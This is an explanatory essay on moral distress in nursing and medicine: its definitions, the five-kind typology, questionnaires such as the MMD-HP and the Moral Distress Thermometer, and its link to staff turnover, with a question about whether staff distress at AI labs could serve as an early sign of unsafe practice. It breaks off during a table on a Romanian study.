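# Moral distress among AI lab staff as a signal of safety culture

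## What are moral distress and safety culture?

Moral distress is the distress people feel when they believe they know the right thing to do but cannot do it, usually because of a constraint at work. The idea comes from nursing. Hospitals have measured moral distress with questionnaires for about twenty-five years, and researchers have studied whether it is associated with resignations and worse care. Safety culture is the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation treats danger when safety competes with other goals, such as speed or cost.

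Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, depend heavily on their own staff to judge whether a model is safe to release. If staff become distressed because they cannot act on their judgement, rising distress might reveal an unsafe practice while there is still time to correct it.

### Two cases

*Moral Distress and Austerity* (Morley, Ives and Bradbury-Jones, 2019) describes a British intensive care unit that was badly short of nurses one Christmas. The nurses kept some patients sedated because there were too few staff to look after them awake. Longer sedation means more time on a ventilator and missed chances for rehabilitation, both of which affect whether a patient survives. Many of the nurses said, "this isn't safe". Phoebe (a pseudonym), the senior nurse who told the story, spoke first of anger and of colleagues who felt abandoned. She agreed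 that "moral distress" was the right name for it only after reflection.

A similar situation could arise at an AI lab. In this invented example, an evaluator tests whether a new model can help an amateur break into computer networks. She asks for four weeks. Her manager gives her six days, because the company has already announced the release date, and then tells her to sign a statement that testing is complete. She thinks six days is far too short to find what a patient user would find in a month. She could refuse, but she expects that a colleague would sign instead and that her next performance review would suffer. She signs, the company releases the model, and as far as she knows nothing bad happens.

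The nurses and the evaluator are distressed because they believe they ought to do something and an obstacle stops them. The distress does not depend on harm following, or on the evaluator being right about the six days.

### Narrow and broad definitions

The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in a 1984 book on nursing ethics. He wrote that it arises when "one knows the right thing to do" but "institutional constraints make it ..." to do it. The constraints he had in mind included doctors' authority over nurses, hospital policies that require treatment to continue, and shortages of staff and time. He distinguished moral distress from moral uncertainty, in which a person does not know which principles apply or even what the problem is, and from moral dilemmas, in which two clear principles call for incompatible acts.

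Some later writers kept the constraint but allowed it to come from inside the person, as self-doubt or a trained habit of following orders. Others dropped it altogether. Brown and Solbakk (2026), in *Moral distress*, sorted 58 papers that proposed or refined a definition. Of these, 25 tied moral distress to institutional constraints, 19 allowed internal ones, and 14 were broader still. They do not claim to have found every definition, but the range gives a fair idea of how unsettled the term is.

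One of the broad definitions, from Campbell and two co-authors, covers any negative feeling about oneself that comes from involvement in a situation one sees as morally undesirable. Their examples include a psychiatrist who persuades a reluctant patient to take a drug for her depression. Two weeks later she kills herself with an overdose of it. He reviews the case, still thinks he made the right decision, and feels terrible. Nobody stopped him from doing what he thought was right, so his distress doesn't fit Jameton's definition.

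Those who favor a broad definition argue that people in these situations feel much the same whether or not an institution blocked them. Phoebe told her interviewer that not knowing the right answer would probably feel worse than knowing it and losing, because she would be unable to "fight my corner". Some critics add that the narrow definition flatters the distressed person, since it implies that the nurse is right and her colleagues are wrong. Those who oppose a broad definition argue that the term ends up covering any bad feeling with a moral cause. Brown and Solbakk try to settle the matter by still requiring a constraint but widening what counts as one. They define moral distress as the felt conflict between "I must" and "I can't", where the "can't" may come from a hospital rule, a lack of courage or ordinary human limits. They also drop Jameton's word "knows", because a mistaken belief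 about what is right distresses a person as much as a true one, just as someone can be truly afraid of something harmless.

The narrow definition is attractive to anyone who wants to use distress as a warning, because it points to an obstacle that an organisation can look for and remove. Morley and colleagues draw a useful distinction between avoidable and unavoidable ethical problems. Better staffing would have prevented the Christmas sedation, but no budget would make it easy to decide when to end life support. Distress over avoidable problems is evidence of how people run the organisation, while distress over unavoidable ones may not be. But a strictly narrow measure would also miss employees who sense that something is wrong and cannot say what. An evaluator with no agreed standard for how long a test should last could easily be in that position.

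### Five kinds of moral distress

The most useful way to handle the dispute is to keep the broad term and label the kinds. Morley, Bradbury-Jones and Ives (2019) did this in *What is 'moral distress' in nursing?*, using interviews with 21 critical care nurses at two British hospitals. The interviewer deliberately did not define moral distress in advance. The researchers identified five kinds of event that cause it from the nurses' stories and named a kind of distress after each. "Moral-constraint distress" is the narrow, original kind. The last column below applies all five to the evaluator's case.

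| Kind | What the person goes through | A nurse's example | The evaluator's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Believes she knows what is right and cannot do it | Joyce thinks a patient should never have had a breathing tube put into his windpipe, but the family wanted it and the senior doctor did not refuse | She thinks the test was too short and signs because her manager tells her to |
| Conflict | Argues openly for what she thinks is right and meets opposition | Rachel urges doctors to let dying patients die, and the doctors carry on | She asks the release meeting for more time and the meeting overrules her |
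| Tension | Has a view and keeps it to herself | Amelia thinks a patient's treatment amounts to torture but does not describe telling the team | She thinks the test was too short and feels she can tell nobody |
| Uncertainty | Senses a wrong but cannot work out what is right | Phoebe describes knowing that "this isn't right" without knowing why | She doubts that six days is enough but cannot say what would be |
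| Dilemma | Faces two duties, neither of which gives way to the other | Isabelle speaks up for a dying patient's wishes and enrages the patient's partner, whom she also wants to look after | Publishing a flaw she found would warn users and would also teach attackers |

Tension and conflict differ mainly in whether the person speaks up, which in this sample varied with seniority. Junior nurses, who often described themselves as "just" nurses, tended to stay quiet, while senior nurses argued and lost. Morley (2020), in slides for hospital staff, gives a typical thought of someone with moral-tension distress: "Nobody wants to hear my opinion about this". An organisation that counts only the objections people raise will therefore detect conflict but miss tension.

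The typology is based on a small sample of 21 nurses, all European and 18 of them women, and on the researchers' interpretation of what each nurse meant. Its categories also overlap. Nurses in open conflict with doctors almost always faced a constraint too, since the doctors made the final decision. When a nurse felt silenced, Morley and colleagues found it hard to tell how much this came from the nurse's own lack of confidence and how much from actual discouragement by the team.

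### Moral residue and the crescendo effect

Some moral distress remains after an episode ends. This moral residue adds to the distress of the next episode. Jameton had noticed part of this by 1993, when he distinguished the initial distress people feel when they meet an obstacle from the reactive distress they feel afterwards because they did not act.

In *Understanding and Addressing Moral Distress*, Epstein and Delgado illustrate the process with the case of Mr Jones, an 82-year-old nursing home resident with dementia who kicks and punches the staff caring for him. Three of them have needed emergency treatment. The nurses believe he needs a mild sedative, but his wife refuses it, and the doctors, who see him only briefly, play the problem down. The nurses' distress grows each week. When Mr Jones has a stroke and goes to hospital, the situation ends and their distress drops sharply, but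 some of it remains because they remember that nobody listened.

In *Moral Distress, Moral Residue, and the Crescendo Effect*, Epstein and Hamric (2009) built a model from this pattern. Distress rises during each episode and falls when the episode ends, but each time it settles at a slightly higher level than before. The distress that remains is the residue, which builds up across episodes. Cases on one ward tend to resemble each other, so a new one brings back the old ones, with the feeling of "here we go again". On this model, the evaluator who signs off a second six-day test starts out more distressed than she was before the first.

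According to the model, some people eventually go morally numb and stop noticing the problem, others object more forcefully, and others burn out. The numbing matters for measurement because a numb person's distress falls while the practice that caused it continues.

The evidence for the model is weaker than its popularity suggests. The model was developed from interviews with nurses and doctors. If residue builds up, people with longer careers should report more distress. Epstein and Delgado cite two studies that found this and one that did not. Researchers also disagree about where residue comes from. Morley and colleagues say it comes from dilemmas, and from uncertainty where a duty is non-negotiable, but not from constraint. Epstein and Hamric consider constraint the usual source.

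### Burnout, moral injury and fear of AI

Burnout is exhaustion, cynicism and reduced effectiveness caused by chronic stress at work, and it can occur without moral conflict. An engineer who has worked seventy-hour weeks for six months on a product she thinks is perfectly safe may be burnt out but have no moral distress. The distinguishing feature of moral distress is the experience of having one's moral values compromised (Hamric, 2014, *A Case Study of Moral Distress*). In practice the two overlap. Understaffing tires people and also stops them from doing what they think is right, and one of the British nurses said that she "can't separate the morality from the management".

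Moral injury is lasting psychological harm from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent what one sees as a serious wrong. The concept comes from studies of war. A soldier who fires on a car under orders, finds a family inside and still cannot forgive himself ten years later has a moral injury. The evaluator who signed the form does not have one, though she might if the model later helped someone shut down a hospital. The border between moral distress and moral injury is not sharp. *A Scoping Review of Moral Stressors, Moral Distress and Moral Injury*, which covers health workers during the COVID-19 pandemic, argues that smaller moral stresses, repeated for long enough, can injure people much as a single terrible event does.

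General fear about what AI may do also differs from moral distress, and at an AI lab it is the easiest of the three to confuse with it. A researcher might lie awake because he thinks advanced AI could end in catastrophe, but also think that his own team tests its models carefully and that his manager would listen if he objected. He is afraid, but nobody is stopping him from doing what he believes is right. If he came to believe that he ought to halt a particular release and found that he could not, he would have moral distress as well. A survey with only the question "How worried are you about AI?" could not distinguish these two states.

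### Safety culture, safety climate and indicators

International nuclear experts brought the phrase "safety culture" into wide use after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. An organisation's safety culture shows most clearly when putting safety first means giving something up, as at the evaluator's lab, where the test needs four weeks and the release date allows six days. Nobody can observe a culture directly, so researchers survey staff about it and call the answers at a given time the safety climate. A typical question might be whether managers would delay a release over a safety concern. A related term, ethical climate, means how far staff believe they can raise ethical problems at work and expect someone to deal with them. Climate surveys cover how staff see their workplace, while questions about moral distress cover how the work affects them.

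Safety specialists also distinguish leading indicators, which change before harm occurs, from lagging indicators, which change afterward. *Twelve deaths in Winnipeg* (Sibbald, 1998) reports that 78 patients had children's heart surgery in Winnipeg, Canada, between March and December 1994, and that 12 died. The death rate among the 34 high-risk patients was 29%, compared with 11% for similar procedures at a Toronto hospital. These death rates are lagging indicators because they could be calculated only after children had died.

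The nurses were alarmed much sooner. Carol Youngson, a senior operating-room nurse, recalled thinking on her first day in surgery with the newly hired surgeon that he had "never done this before". The surgeon said that he was a scapegoat for the hospital's many problems. According to Ceci (2004), in *Nursing, knowledge and power*, nurses kept trying throughout the year to get someone to address their concerns. The judge who led the inquest found that the concerns were legitimate and that the hospital had not taken them seriously, the medical journal CMAJ reported. He also found that five of the deaths involved mismanagement, surgical error or misadventure and were at least possibly preventable.

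### The early-warning argument

The case for treating moral distress as a leading indicator is a chain of four links:

1. An unsafe practice exists.
2. Staff notice it.
3. They feel blocked from correcting it.
4. Someone can measure their distress before harm occurs.

The judge's findings in Winnipeg fit the first three. Nobody measured the nurses' distress, so we can only guess what a measurement would have shown. A score might have added little, since the nurses were already telling the hospital what was wrong. Ceci argues that the hospital disregarded them because of settled habits about whose knowledge counted as credible. Managers might have found a score for a whole unit harder to dismiss than one nurse's complaint, or they might have ignored that too.

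Any of the links between unsafe practice and measured distress can fail. Staff can feel distress when no unsafe practice exists, because of a mistaken belief or a dilemma that no employer could have prevented. They can also overlook a dangerous practice, especially if each team sees only part of it. Those who do notice may not feel blocked, either because they can fix the problem or because they have gone numb. Only in the second case does the lack of distress hide a danger. Surveys can also come too late. A lab that surveys its staff once a year might release a model a week after a rushed test, and by the next survey the most distressed staff may have left or learned to keep quiet.

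A lab would also have to trace a high score back to the practice that caused it, if any did. A case in *Moral distress in health care professionals* (Hamric, Davis and Childress, 2006) shows how hard this could be. A man in his seventies with failing kidneys is in intensive care after a stroke, and the senior doctor wants him stable enough for bowel surgery. His nurse is distressed because she believes he never gave informed consent to dialysis. The junior doctor thinks the consent was adequate, but is distressed because further treatment looks futile. Each of them says, "my hands are tied also". Counting distressed staff would give a total of two, but the hospital couldn't tell from that number whether to look at its consent procedure or its plans for surgery.

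## How is moral distress measured?

Nearly all research on moral distress relies on self-report questionnaires, because staffing records and blood tests can't show whether someone feels blocked from doing what is right. In most of these questionnaires, staff rate how often they encounter each of a list of troubling situations and how much it distresses them. The shortest has a single question.

### From intensive care nurses to all hospital staff

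In 2001 the nursing researcher Mary Corley and her colleagues published the Moral Distress Scale for intensive care nurses. Its items were short descriptions of hospital situations, such as carrying out a doctor's orders for unnecessary tests on terminally ill patients. *Linguistic and psychometric validation of a German version* (Forster, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) gives the scale's length as 32 items, while *The Swedish translation and cultural adaptation of the Measure of Moral Distress* gives it as 38.

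The scale was long, and few people outside intensive care nursing could use it. Ann Hamric, co-author of the crescendo model, and a colleague cut it to 21 items and extended it to doctors, but they did not report how well the shorter version worked. In 2012 Hamric's group published a tested version, the Moral Distress Scale-Revised (MDS-R). It covered more causes of distress and more kinds of ward, and it came in six parallel forms, with separate adult and children's care versions for nurses, doctors and other professionals.

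Having six forms was clumsy, and most of the items still concerned the treatment of individual patients. Epstein, Whitehead and colleagues (2019) set out to fix both problems in *Enhancing Understanding of Moral Distress*. They pooled data from 22 earlier studies and read 301 situations that respondents had written in. They also reviewed 14 recent papers and 209 causes of distress that staff had raised in moral distress consultations. They then dropped three of the 21 items, merged four into two, reworded three and added eleven. The result was the 27-item Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals (MMD-HP), a single form for every profession. The new items cover problems in teams and the wider organisation, such as paperwork requirements so heavy that patients suffer. Anyone looking for unsafe practices needs questions like these because they concern how the hospital is run.

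### How the MMD-HP score works

The *Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals (MMD-HP)* opens with the narrow definition of moral distress. Respondents then give each of the 27 situations two ratings. The first is frequency, from 0 (never) to 4 (very frequently). The second is distress, from 0 (none) to 4 (very distressed). The scorer multiplies the two ratings for each item and adds up the products:

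total = (frequency × distress for item 1) + … + (frequency × distress for item 27)

Each product is at most 16, so the total ranges from 0 to 432 (27 × 16). Respondents can also write in two situations of their own, which do not count towards the total.

Here are three invented ratings from one nurse:

| Situation | Frequency | Distress | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for more patients than she safely can | 3 | 3 | 9 |
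| Paperwork requirements that harm patient care | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Pressure to do nothing about a colleague's unreported error | 1 | 4 | 4 |

These items add 17 points to her total. The paperwork, a daily nuisance, counts as much as the unreported error, which may be the worst thing that has happened to her at work. Someone responsible for safety would want to hear about the error first. Oelhafen, Monteverde and Trachsel (2024), in *Overestimating prevalence?*, object to multiplying frequency by intensity for this reason. They add that the two ratings probably have different causes, since frequency depends heavily on the ward and its workload, while intensity may depend on how a person copes.

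Multiplying frequency by distress causes a worse problem when either rating is zero. Suppose a nurse sees dangerous understaffing every day and has gone numb to it. She rates the frequency 4 and the distress 0, so the product is 0, the same as if her ward had never been short of staff. The form also instructs people to rate how distressed they would be by situations they have never encountered, but multiplying by a frequency of zero discards the answer.

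Adding up the products also hides how the ratings are spread across items. A person with seven items at the maximum and twenty at zero scores 112, almost the same as the 108 scored by a person who rates every item 2 for frequency and 2 for distress. The first may work somewhere with a few terrible problems, and the second somewhere mildly bad in every respect.

In the German data, some important items contribute little to the total score. Forster and colleagues surveyed intensive care nurses at two university hospitals, and the 147 with complete answers averaged 107 points. Three items concern obstacles to reporting: pressure to ignore a colleague's error, too little support to report a violation, and fear of retribution for speaking up. At least half of the nurses scored zero on each of these items, which together contributed about 6 of the 107 points. If the average score for fear of retribution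 doubled, the average total would rise by less than two points.

The simplest remedy is to keep the frequency and distress columns separate, which requires no extra data because respondents already fill in both. *Measuring moral distress and moral injury*, a systematic review of 42 scales, also supports this separation. It found that most scales mix exposure to troubling events with the effects on the person, while three measure only exposure and seven measure only effects. The review recommends using most moral distress scales only to assess exposure. The frequency column is more direct evidence of unsafe practices, since "I often have more patients than I can safely care for" is close to a plain safety report. The distress column helps rank the problems by how much they trouble the people who see them.

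### Patient, team and system

Moral distress has causes at three levels. At the patient level, a family might insist on treatment that does more harm than good. At the team level, colleagues might communicate badly or hide mistakes. At the system level, the hospital might lack staff, beds or money.

Epstein and colleagues checked these levels with a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of items people tend to answer alike. They found four groups because the team items split into two. *Moral Distress and Intention to Leave Current Position Among Registered Dietitians* gives the size of each group.

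| Group | Items | Maximum score | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 8 | 128 | Care suffers because the hospital lacks beds or equipment |
| Patient | 6 | 96 | A family insists on aggressive treatment that the respondent thinks is wrong |
| Team, among staff | 7 | 112 | The respondent feels unsafe among colleagues |
| Team, towards patients | 6 | 96 | The team gives a family inconsistent messages |

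The levels matter because similar totals can come from very different problems. *Translation and validation of the Japanese version* (Fujii, Katayama and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 98 among 308 staff, nearly all doctors and nurses, at four hospitals. This is close to the German average of 107. In Japan, the highest-scoring item for both doctors and nurses was following a family's insistence on aggressive treatment, at about 8 points out of 16. German nurses gave that item only 4.4, and their highest-scoring item was a lack of resources, equipment or beds, at 7.9. Managers can do something about a shortage of beds, but they have much less power over what families want.

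### Does the score reflect the organisation?

Researchers test the MMD-HP by predicting what its scores should look like if it measures moral distress and then checking those predictions, because there is no true measure of moral distress to compare it with. Epstein and colleagues gave the questionnaire to nurses, doctors and other professionals at two American academic medical centres over three weeks and analysed 653 responses.

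As the researchers predicted, nurses scored higher than physicians, with an average of 112.3 against 96.3. People considering leaving their jobs also scored higher, as predicted, averaging 168.4 against 94.3 for everyone else. The second gap is far larger. If scores followed a bell curve, there would be about a 78% chance that a random person considering leaving would outscore a random colleague who was not, but only about a 57% chance that a random nurse would outscore a random physician.

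The difference between professions was not confirmed in Japan, where physicians averaged 104 and nurses 97, a gap that chance could easily explain. The link with leaving held up better. Japanese staff who had ever intended to leave over moral distress, or still did, averaged 114, compared with 86 for the rest. But this link is partly a result of how the questionnaire is designed. The MMD-HP includes a question about whether people have considered leaving *because of moral distress*, which they answer just after rating 27 distressing situations, so answering yes is nearly the same as reporting a high score.

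The best evidence that the score reflects the workplace comes from a third prediction. The same 653 people filled in the Hospital Ethical Climate Survey, a questionnaire about how the hospital and the people in it deal with ethical problems. People who reported more moral distress tended to describe a worse ethical climate. The correlation was −0.55, which means the two scores share about 30% of their variation. If moral distress depended only on temperament, it should have little connection with an accurate description of the workplace.

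The true correlation is probably weaker than −0.55, because the same people supplied both scores in the same survey. Someone in a bleak mood will tend to report more distress and describe the hospital more harshly. If mood explained 16% of the variation in each score, it would produce a correlation of −0.16 even if distress and climate were otherwise unrelated. The two questionnaires also overlap in content. The distress scale's item "Fear retribution if I speak up" would fit just as well in a survey of ethical climate.

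A fairer test would split each ward's staff at random and compare the distress one half reports with the climate the other half describes, so that one person's mood could not affect both scores. A strong correlation across many wards would be much better evidence that the scale measures something about the ward.

### Moral distress or overwork?

A high score could also come from ordinary job stress. Oelhafen and colleagues argue that the scales cannot separate the two, because many items describe a moral problem and a bad working condition at once. One of their examples is working with people "who are not as competent" as patients need, which may trouble a nurse's conscience but also gives her more work.

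Oelhafen and colleagues cite two surveys that suggest working conditions sometimes cause most of the harm. Among 391 Japanese psychiatric nurses, low staffing was the only reliable predictor of burnout, and unethical conduct and violations of patients' rights did not predict it. Among 280 Swiss midwives, a sense of unequal power was the strongest predictor of lasting problems such as poor sleep, while moral conflict was not a relevant factor. Oelhafen and colleagues admit that these surveys also mix moral and other causes, so the results are not conclusive.

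Similarly, in the German study, nurses' MMD-HP scores correlated more strongly with their answers to a workload questionnaire (0.70) than with their answers on the Moral Distress Thermometer (0.60), which is also meant to measure moral distress. Forster and colleagues treat both correlations as support for the German version, and overwork should produce moral distress. But the stronger correlation with workload may mean that the MMD-HP is picking up strain in general.

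How strictly a measure must separate moral distress from fatigue depends on its use. A psychologist studying how moral distress affects people needs a clear separation. A hospital looking for danger can be less strict, because a ward too busy to care for its patients properly is unsafe whether the nurses feel guilty or merely exhausted. The hospital would be mistaken only if it took a high score as proof that staff had seen wrongdoing.

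### The Moral Distress Thermometer

The MMD-HP takes a long time to complete. In the German study, at least 7.5% of answers were missing for every item from the thirteenth onward, which Forster and colleagues attributed to possible fatigue. Scores are also slow to change. The form sets no period for the frequency ratings, so distressing events from three years ago can still raise today's score. Researchers can specify a period, and the German team asked about the previous three months.

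In 2012 Lucia Wocial and Michael Weaver introduced a much quicker measure, the Moral Distress Thermometer, which is a picture of a thermometer marked from 0 to 10. After reading the narrow definition of moral distress, respondents circle the number that fits the past two weeks, including today. Every second number has a label, from "none" at 0 through "uncomfortable" at 4 and "intense" at 8 to "worst possible" at 10. The question isn't specific to hospitals, and its speed suits large surveys such as one of US physicians in 2026.

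The Moral Distress Thermometer agrees only fairly well with the longer scales. *Adaptation and validation of moral distress thermometer in Chinese nurses* reports that, in the original tests, it had a moderate correlation with the adult-care version of Corley's scale and a low correlation with the children's version. Fischer Grönlund, Isaksson and Brännström (2023), in *Moral distress thermometer*, tested a Swedish translation on 80 hospital staff and found moderate correlations with the MMD-HP total and with all its parts except the patient-level items. The average score was 2.3, and the most common was 0. Respondents who had considered leaving a job over moral distress but stayed averaged 3.7, compared with 1.9 for those who had left and 1.6 for those who had never considered leaving. Respondents also tended to choose the numbers with labels, so in practice the scale has closer to six points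 than eleven.

One weakness is that the score doesn't show what caused the distress. If a ward's average rises from 2 to 5 in a fortnight, something has probably changed, but the manager has to ask what. The narrow definition is another weakness, because someone whose distress comes from uncertainty could circle 0.

### Asking twice a week

The Moral Distress Sub-Categorization Survey deals with both weaknesses. Nurses report how often and how strongly they have felt each of the five kinds of moral distress in the typology by Morley and colleagues. In *Sub-categories of moral distress among nurses*, Morley, Bena and colleagues (2023) sent the survey to American nurses twice a week for six weeks and asked each time about the previous 72 hours. People have less to remember over so short a period, and a bad week appears in the results within days.

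At the start, 246 nurses took part. Moral-conflict distress (speaking up and meeting opposition) was the most frequent kind, and moral-tension distress (feeling unable to speak up) was the most intense. The same two kinds ranked highest over the following weeks. Nurses sought help from colleagues more often than from formal services such as ethics consultation.

The most painful kind of distress was one that a count of complaints would miss. Moral distress in the narrow, original sense was neither the most frequent kind nor the most intense. For early warning, these are the most interesting findings from any of the scales.

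The evidence is thin, though. Only 80 of the 246 nurses, about a third, answered three or more times. The rest may have been too busy, too upset or not distressed enough to respond, and each explanation would bias the results differently. Most staff may also be unwilling to answer questions twice a week. The survey covered plans to leave and actual departures, but the group was too small to show much about departures. If a fifth of nurses resign each year, only about two out of 80 would do so in six weeks.

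### What counts as a high score?

No agreed score on the MMD-HP separates high moral distress from low. *Prevalence and Risk Factors of Moral Distress Among Surgeons* states this and interprets scores only within the group under study. Researchers who use thresholds choose them in ways that are hard to defend. For the Thermometer, *Mental burden and moral distress among oncologists and oncology nurses in Germany* counts 5 or more as high, a cutoff taken from a similar thermometer for distress in cancer patients. An Italian survey, *Levels of Moral Distress among Health Care Professionals*, instead reports that 45% of respondents felt "uncomfortable" or worse.

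An Iranian version of the MDS-R has 18 items and a maximum score of 288. *The relationship between teamwork and moral distress among NICU nurses* divides that range into equal thirds and labels them low, moderate and high. Each item's score is its frequency rating multiplied by its distress rating, so the midpoint ratings of 2 and 2 give 4, only a quarter of the maximum of 16. The equal thirds don't account for this. A nurse who rated all 18 situations 3 for frequency and 3 for distress would score 162 and count as "moderate", even though all her ratings were above the midpoint.

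An early warning doesn't need a universal threshold, because a hospital can compare each ward with its own past and look for a rise. This works, but less well for small groups, because individual total scores vary widely. The standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) was about 60 points in both the Japanese and the German samples. If 20 people from a ward answered this year and a different 20 next year, the average would have to move by about 37 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Surveying the same people twice would reduce that figure, because each person's two scores tend to be similar, but the hospital would need a way to link their answers.

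### What if the distressed person is wrong?

Kolbe and de Melo-Martin (2022), in *Moral Distress: What Are We Measuring?*, make a more basic objection. They argue that if the aim is to find and remove illegitimate constraints on staff, the instruments should provide information about those constraints, but don't. A score cannot show whether the person understood the medical and practical facts, whether the distress is really moral, or whether anyone should try to eliminate it.

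They are right about the score, because an MMD-HP item about "unnecessary or inappropriate tests" records the respondent's opinion of the tests. A nurse who misunderstands why a doctor ordered a scan may be as distressed as one who has spotted a real abuse, and their answers will look the same. Experience also changes what people find troubling. Oelhafen and colleagues report that some midwives were distressed by late abortions, especially when nobody had explained the decision to them, while experienced midwives did not generally see abortion as a moral issue.

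One published reply, *Measuring Moral Distress* (2023), accepts much of the criticism and proposes to improve the tools by educating clinicians. Training might help people tell moral distress from frustration, but it could not make them right about the scan. A stronger answer is that the questionnaire does not need to settle who is right. Its items are worded as beliefs, with phrases such as "what I consider to be", so a high score can be a reason to review the tests even though it does not show whether the clinicians are right about them. The nurses in Winnipeg turned out to be right about the surgery, but the hospital could have learned that only by examining the operations. The drawback of this answer is that every high score needs an investigation, and some investigations will find nothing.

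### Using the scales in other places

Almost every item on the MMD-HP describes a clinical scene, and some don't even suit hospitals in every country. Forster and colleagues dropped two items, one on withholding a patient's prognosis and one on informed consent. Both performed poorly in the statistical analysis, and they made little sense to nurses in Germany, where doctors are responsible for these matters.

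Adapting a scale for another profession is harder still. A scale for human medicine, for example, has no item about an owner who wants a healthy animal put down for convenience. Baysal, Goy and colleagues (2024), in *Moral distress measurement in animal care workers*, searched for scales developed or tested for people who look after animals. Out of 455 records they found one suitable study, which adapted the MMD-HP for vets. They rated the quality of the adapted scale's development as doubtful and its coverage of the subject as inconsistent. They judged the original MMD-HP's coverage sufficient, but rated its development as doubtful too and the evidence behind it as low in quality. Under the standards they applied, an adapted questionnaire counts as a new instrument, and its developers must show again that the items are relevant. The same would apply to items rewritten for AI work.

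The groups of items also differ between translations. When Forster and colleagues tested the original four groups on their German data, the fit was only 0.75 on a common index where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90. They found four different groups that fit somewhat better, at 0.81, but they tested these on the same nurses whose answers had suggested them. The original groups came closer in Japan, at 0.88, but one further analysis there supported three groups and another supported one. A Korean version of the MDS-R has five groups, according to *Impact of Nurse–Physician Collaboration, Moral Distress, and Professional Autonomy on Job Satisfaction*.

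Forster and colleagues suggest that health systems really differ in what causes distress, so the scores for each group of items may be more useful than the total. That is reasonable within one country, once someone has confirmed the groups on new data. Until then, the individual items are safer to rely on. If the answers about unsafe patient numbers worsen on one ward, the hospital knows where to look, however the items are grouped. The Thermometer avoids the problem because it is a single question, with no groups or clinical scenarios. It can be used in almost any workplace, provided that someone follows it up by asking what is wrong.

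## Do morally distressed staff leave?

Hospital staff who report more moral distress are more likely to say they intend to leave their jobs. Researchers have found this among doctors, nurses and dietitians in several countries. Almost all of these researchers asked about turnover intention (a stated plan or wish to leave) and did not check who actually left. The difference matters for early warning because the next survey can still reach staff who want to leave, but usually not those who have left.

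### The largest survey

*Moral Distress and Occupational Burnout in US Physicians* (Tutty, West and colleagues, 2026) is by far the largest of these studies. It surveyed US doctors of all specialties between October 2023 and March 2024. The 5,741 who were still in practice and completed the Moral Distress Thermometer averaged 3.3 out of 10, and 39.1% of them had high moral distress.

"High" here means a score of 4 or more on the 0–10 Thermometer. The paper's methods and results both use that cutoff, but one figure caption gives it as "higher than 4". In press coverage, HealthExec's *Moral distress in physicians* gives both versions, and Becker's Physician Leadership's *The moral injury crushing physicians* incorrectly describes the scale as four-point. A score of 4 is labeled "uncomfortable", so some physicians in the "high" group may have felt only fairly mild distress.

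| | Low distress (0–3) | High distress (4–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to leave current practice within two years | 18.2% | 34.5% |
| Intends to cut clinical hours within a year | 23.6% | 33.9% |
| Has at least one symptom of burnout | 30.7% | 75.1% |
| Finds the work highly fulfilling | 46.5% | 12.8% |

Highly distressed physicians were nearly twice as likely as the rest to intend to leave. But about two-thirds of the highly distressed group did not report that intention, and 45% of the physicians who did intend to leave had low distress. A resignation is therefore weak evidence that the person who resigned was morally distressed.

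The gap in burnout was wider than the gap in intention to leave. Tutty and colleagues did not adjust for burnout, so it could account for part of the difference in intention to leave. Response rates were also low, at 7.5% for the main online survey and about 12% for a paper version and an online version with a $20 gift card. A follow-up survey of people who had not responded found similar levels of burnout, but the researchers report no such comparison for moral distress.

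They also gave the Thermometer to about 3,500 workers in other fields. More than half scored 0, and only 14.2% scored 4 or more, compared with 41.6% of physicians in the same age range. Physicians may face more situations in which they can't do what they think is right, or people outside medicine may have such experiences without thinking of them as moral distress. Either way, anyone who uses the Thermometer in another industry should expect much lower baseline scores.

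### How strong is the link?

Smaller surveys have had similar results. *Prevalence of severe moral distress among healthcare providers in Saudi Arabia* (Almutairi, Salam and colleagues, 2019) found that 42.8% of about 320 doctors and nurses were willing to leave their jobs. The odds of being willing to leave were 3.16 times as high among those with severe moral distress. If 30% of the less distressed staff were willing to leave, that ratio would put the figure for severely distressed staff at about 58%, which is roughly twice as high, not three times.

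*Moral Distress and Intention to Leave Current Position Among Registered Dietitians* analysed 183 dietitians in Sweden, 34 of whom were considering leaving. Those 34 had a median MMD-HP score of 120, compared with 62 for the others. Each extra point was associated with 1.6% higher odds of considering leaving, so the 58-point gap between the medians corresponds to about two and a half times the odds.

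Asking staff about leaving *because of moral distress* exaggerates the link between distress and leaving, as the 2019 validation of the MMD-HP illustrated. Two Saudi studies from 2026 avoided this by measuring turnover intention with a separate three-question scale. *Linking Work Environment to Turnover Intention* (Alrashedi, Almaslamani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 188 emergency nurses at four hospitals in the Hail region. *Moral Distress and Turnover Intention Among Nurses in Saudi Arabia* (Alharbi and Hakamy, 2026) surveyed 160 nurses in intensive care, cancer and emergency units. Both found a modest correlation of 0.33 between moral distress and turnover intention, which means the two share about 11% of their variation.

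The Hail researchers also asked whether moral distress explains why nurses want to leave bad workplaces. They treated it as a path with two steps. In the first, nurses who rated their work environment one standard deviation better scored 0.251 standard deviations lower on moral distress. In the second, nurses who scored one standard deviation higher on moral distress scored 0.202 standard deviations higher on turnover intention. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through moral distress:

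−0.251 × 0.202 = −0.051

The overall link between work environment and turnover intention was −0.442, and moral distress accounted for only about 12% of it. Most of what makes nurses want to leave a badly run department apparently has little to do with moral distress as the MMD-HP measures it. *Impact of ethical climate, moral distress, and moral sensitivity on turnover intention*, a study of 123 kidney dialysis nurses, reports a similar pattern. Turnover intention correlated more strongly with ethical climate (−0.55) than with moral distress (0.46). An employer who only wanted to predict resignations would do better to ask staff about the workplace than about their moral distress.

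### Does the cause of the distress matter?

A small Romanian study bears most directly on whether distress reveals anything about an organisation. Petrișor, Breazu and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Moral Distress with Anxiety, Depression, and an Intention to Leave*, gave the MMD-HP to 79 intensive care nurses during the COVID-19 pandemic and compared the 21 who intended to leave with the 58 who did not. The last column of the table below gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two groups did not really differ.

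| Items | Maximum score | Average, intending to leave | Average, not intending to leave | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 128 | 47.7 | 36.7 | 0.042 |
| Patient | 96 | 27.9 | 22.6 | 0.20 |
| Team | 208 | 47.4 | 41.3 | 0.40 |
| All 27 items | 432 | 123.0 | 100.7 | 0.12 |

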